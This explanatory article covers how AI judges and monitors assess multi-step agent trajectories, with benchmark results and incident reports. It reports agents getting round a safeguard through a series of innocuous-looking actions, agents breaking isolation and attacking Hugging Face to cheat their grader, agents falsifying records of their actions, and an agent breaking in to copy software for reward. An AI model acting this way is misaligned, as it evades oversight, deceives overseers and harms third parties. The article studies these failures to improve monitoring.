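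A developer could keep a random group of users on the old model and compare the two groups after several months. This would be better evidence than approval ratings, and it might reveal a harm nobody had predicted. But it would show only that the new model as a whole did harm. Researchers would still have to work out which answers caused the harm before they could tell a judge what to reject.

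## Can a judge see harm that is spread across many steps?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as email, file storage or a web browser, and one task may take dozens of steps. The full sequence of steps, called a trajectory, can do harm even if every step looks acceptable and none causes the harm alone. This kind of harm can happen in an afternoon, unlike the harm that builds up over months of conversation.

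### Three ordinary requests can expose medical notes

Suppose that a small company is moving to a new floor and its staff use an AI agent for office administration. The agent receives three requests:

1. On Monday, the office manager asks it to add Ben, a contractor who is planning the move, to a group called "Move team".
2. On Tuesday, a team leader asks it to let the Move team open a folder called "Desks", which contains the seating plan.
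3. On Wednesday, the personnel manager asks it to save five employees' medical notes in "Desks", because she is working out who needs to sit near the lift.

The agent carries out all three requests, and Ben can now read the medical notes. Nobody asked for him to have that access, and each person was entitled to make their own request.

A judge that sees each of the three steps alone should pass all of them. Each verdict would be correct, but the judge would still miss the harm. Knowing more about medicine or privacy law wouldn't help, because the judge still couldn't see the other two steps.

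Undoing any one of the three steps would make the notes private again. Wednesday's step may look like the harmful one only because it came last. If Ben had been added to the group last, that step would have exposed the notes. The judge therefore can't look for one bad step the way it can look for one harmful passage in an answer.

The judge could catch the problem on Wednesday if it remembered the earlier steps or looked up who can open the folder. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent reads customers' emails to summarize their feedback, saves what it finds in a working file, and then emails the team a summary that still contains the raw customer data. People can also create such cases deliberately. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that a harmful aim can be split into requests that each look plausible.

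### Programs and proofs often have a final test

A long program can fail in the same way. One part may calculate a price in pounds, and another may take a price in pence and add a delivery charge. Each part works as described, but together they charge the customer the wrong amount.

Proofs are different in principle, because if every step really follows from earlier ones, so does the conclusion. But a judge knows only which steps look right. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake that the judge overlooks, the proof has only a 37% chance of being sound.

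Judges can often check the correctness of a whole output without relying on anyone's impression of its parts. A programmer can run the program on an order whose total is known, and a mathematician can write the proof in a formal language and run a proof checker, a program that verifies each step mechanically. But tests cover only the cases that somebody tries, and a proof checker doesn't show whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

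The office could also run a test in which a program tries to open every medical note from Ben's account. This would reveal the exposure regardless of the order of the steps. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) applies fixed checks like this, where possible, to an agent's commands, their results and the changes they make. It uses a language model as the judge when a violation depends on what a request or an action means.

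Such tests catch only harms that somebody has thought of. According to *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), benchmarks that examine whole trajectories verify violations with task-specific rules in predefined scenarios. A shop's programmer knows that the total on the bill has to be right, but the company in the example would have had to foresee that medical notes might end up in a folder about desks. The test also has to run before Ben reads the notes, because removing him from the group afterwards won't make him forget them.

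### A monitor with a memory did better than a judge of single steps

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested whether a monitor works better when it keeps track of earlier steps. They collected 357 trajectories of Claude Sonnet working through 40 simulated office and technical tasks. Their monitor keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions were reversible. Fixed rules convert this record into one of five risk levels, and the monitor estimates from past trajectories how likely a violation is within the next few steps.

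They compared the monitor with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, which judged each step alone or with the three most recent actions. The test set had 38 trajectories with violations and 34 without. The last column is calculated from the other two, as it was for the filters tested on PKU-SafeRLHF.

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cut in the odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, one step at a time | 47% | 38% | 1.3 |
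| Haiku, with the last three actions | 42% | 47% | 1.3 |
| Monitor with a running record | 5% | 12% | about 17 |

Giving Haiku three actions of context made it more likely to object but no better at telling violations from safe work. This fits the office example, where a short memory doesn't help if the step that matters happened on Monday.

The monitor's lead is probably exaggerated, though. The rules that drive it also produced most of the gold labels, so it was partly graded against its own output. The rules use the type of tool and file, not the contents of an email. An agent that removed every name before sending a summary could still be labeled as leaking data, and a judge that passed it would be recorded as having missed a violation. All 100 trajectories from research and communication tasks were labeled violations, which suggests the rules were strict.

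### Strong judges catch most unsafe trajectories but reject many safe ones

A simpler approach is to show the judge the whole trajectory once the agent has finished. *R-Judge* (2024) was an early test of this, built from agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions later efforts such as OS-Harm, which covers agents that operate computers, and AgentAuditor, which combines an automated judge with its own test set.

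R-Judge has become fairly easy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified 91% of its trajectories correctly, but only 69% of those in ATBench, which are about eight times as long. Of ATBench's 1,000 trajectories, 497 are unsafe. Language models generated the trajectories, sometimes introducing a risk early that took effect only several turns later.

The table shows some of the results, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures. AgentDoG is a small model that its developers trained to judge trajectories, and the last two judges are filters made for conversations.

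| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cut in the odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 40% | 4.7 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 11% | 61% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 23% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 18% | 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99.6% | 0.6% | 1.0 |

The best of these judges cut the odds of harm by a factor of less than 5, while the best filter on the single answers in PKU-SafeRLHF cut them by a factor of about 15. The material is too different for a strict comparison, and OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since these tests in spring 2026.

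Qwen3Guard missed nearly everything, but its standard instructions are to assess only the last message, as are Llama Guard's. In one ATBench trajectory, an agent runs a diagnostic check on a car. The output shows that the check changed a collision-avoidance setting when it should only have read data. The agent then reports that the vehicle appears secure. That message contains nothing a content filter would forbid, so this failure is weak evidence that the filter could not have recognized the harm if its instructions had covered the earlier steps.

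A capable judge can evidently connect distant steps. GPT-5.4, the strongest judge, caught 96% of the trajectories in which an early risk took effect much later, compared with 85% of all unsafe trajectories in the same analysis. A small Qwen model caught only 6% of the delayed ones. Some of GPT-5.4's success may come from a tendency to reject trajectories in general, since it also rejected 40% of the safe ones.

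Judges were much worse at identifying what had gone wrong. When GPT-5.4 had to choose among 14 kinds of failure, it picked the right one 13.5% of the time. The categories overlap, and people who had studied them matched the final labels only 67% of the time, but that is still about five times GPT-5.4's rate. A developer who learns only that a 50-step trajectory was unsafe doesn't know which behavior to discourage.

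It is hard to tell how accurate the gold labels are. Five reviewers checked all 1,000 trajectories and changed the safe-or-unsafe label on only five trajectories. Either the automatic labels were very accurate, or the reviewers, who could see those labels, tended to defer to them.

### Agreement with people depends on the criteria

*LPS-Bench* (2026) compared an automated judge of trajectories with people. Two annotators independently labelled 216 trajectories of agents doing long tasks on computers, and agreed on 210. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave the same verdict on 202 of those 210, or 96%.

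Pairs of annotators for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) agreed on only 80% of 160 trajectories, and GPT-5.4 matched 85% of the labels they agreed on. One likely reason agreement was higher in the LPS-Bench comparison is that everyone there had a safety criterion written for the particular case, much like a rubric for medical advice. The ForesightSafety-SAGE annotators had to decide more generally whether the agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries. The 85% figure also excludes disputed cases, which makes the judge look better. GPT-5.4 matched 78% of the individual labels, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other.

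Two studies also tested judges on helpfulness. In *DailySafe* (2026), which covers everyday tasks that involve images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual verdicts on safety in 89.7% of 300 trajectories and on helpfulness in 88.0%, a difference of five trajectories. The overall agreement doesn't show whether the 31 mismatches on safety were mostly missed harms or mostly false alarms.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) found a much larger gap between how often people agreed about risk and about helpfulness. When annotators scored the same trajectories from 0 to 3, they gave identical scores 91.5% of the time for the risk of the agent's tool use and 49.6% of the time for its helpfulness. When they disagreed about risk, they nearly always differed by more than one point, since counting neighbouring scores as agreement raised the figure only to 91.7%. The higher agreement about risk supports the idea that harm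 is easier to judge, and contrasts with BeaverTails, where people agreed slightly less about harm. But the support is weaker if most of the tool use carried no risk, because agreement by chance would then be high, and helpfulness is again a poor stand-in for correctness.

### Judges often stop an agent too early

A verdict on a finished trajectory can serve as a training signal, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. A judge that watches an agent at work has to decide after every step whether to interrupt, and each decision is another chance for a false alarm. If it wrongly objects to 1% of harmless steps, and these errors are independent, it will interrupt about 63% of harmless 100-step trajectories.

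*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as judges of this kind on 1,139 simulated trajectories. Each trajectory has a first warning sign and a later turn at which the harm becomes irreversible. For example, an agent learns that some files carry a "critical asset" tag, and later deletes them without confirmation. After every turn, the judge read everything so far and decided whether to step in.

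The best judge, GPT-4o, interrupted between those two points and named the right kind of risk in 41% of cases. It interrupted before the first warning sign in 31% of cases and too late in fewer than 1%. On average, the 16 models interrupted too early in 47% of cases. Their low rate of late interruptions is weak evidence of skill, because every trajectory in the benchmark leads to harm, and a judge that always objected at the first turn would never be late. GPT-4o also wrote the first version of the gold labels, which may have helped it come first.

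Sun and colleagues found that many of the openly available models were reacting to alarming words. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, these models lost much of their ability to intervene usefully. The three office requests contain no alarming words, except perhaps "medical".

People can't always say where the harm begins either. *DreamGuard* (2026) had annotators look for the earliest step in each unsafe trajectory that would cause a concrete hazard. Where the record didn't support a reliable answer, it kept only a label for the whole trajectory, so those cases have no gold label for training or testing a judge of single steps.

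### OpenAI's safeguards looked at one action at a time

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, but the model got around the block through a series of actions that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can halt the session until the user has reviewed it.

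This seems to be a case where each step is acceptable but nobody would approve of the whole. The model had written openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the safeguard, so anyone who read those comments would have understood what it was doing. The harm was hard to recognize only for a safeguard that checked each action separately.

To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior and missed only minor cases, but it gives no numbers. The same kinds of failure had prompted the new safeguards, so the test was probably easier than new situations would be. OpenAI doesn't say how often the monitor stopped harmless work, though it has since adjusted the system to interrupt less.

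### In the Hugging Face attack, much of the harm was plain to see

A far more serious incident happened that same month, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym. METR, an AI safety research organization, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored their tasks, so they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible.

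Parts of this were hard to recognize. The communication began innocuously in May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed. By July, the work was spread across agents as well as steps. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances at a task but gave the others useful information. A judge that read one agent's entire trajectory would have seen only part of the project.

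METR's team also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and had to leave much of the work to AI models that it describes as often unreliable. Agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, and the AI classifiers that searched for this missed several cases.

Other parts were easier to judge. Breaking into another company's servers is harmful even as a single step, and METR found that agents recognized the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, a review model it offers with its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trajectory it tested. The model wasn't running during the evaluation. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than research runs like this one.

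People also had warnings before the attack. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until July 20. People failed to look, but the leaders responsible for incident response also failed to grasp the significance of the messages that staff had found.

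OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had happened, and METR's investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

The incident also shows how a judge of correctness can encourage harmful steps. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that drove the attack and found that it had increasingly probed its surroundings for things it wasn't supposed to use. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The copy was correct, so the agent earned its reward, and training made that behavior more likely.
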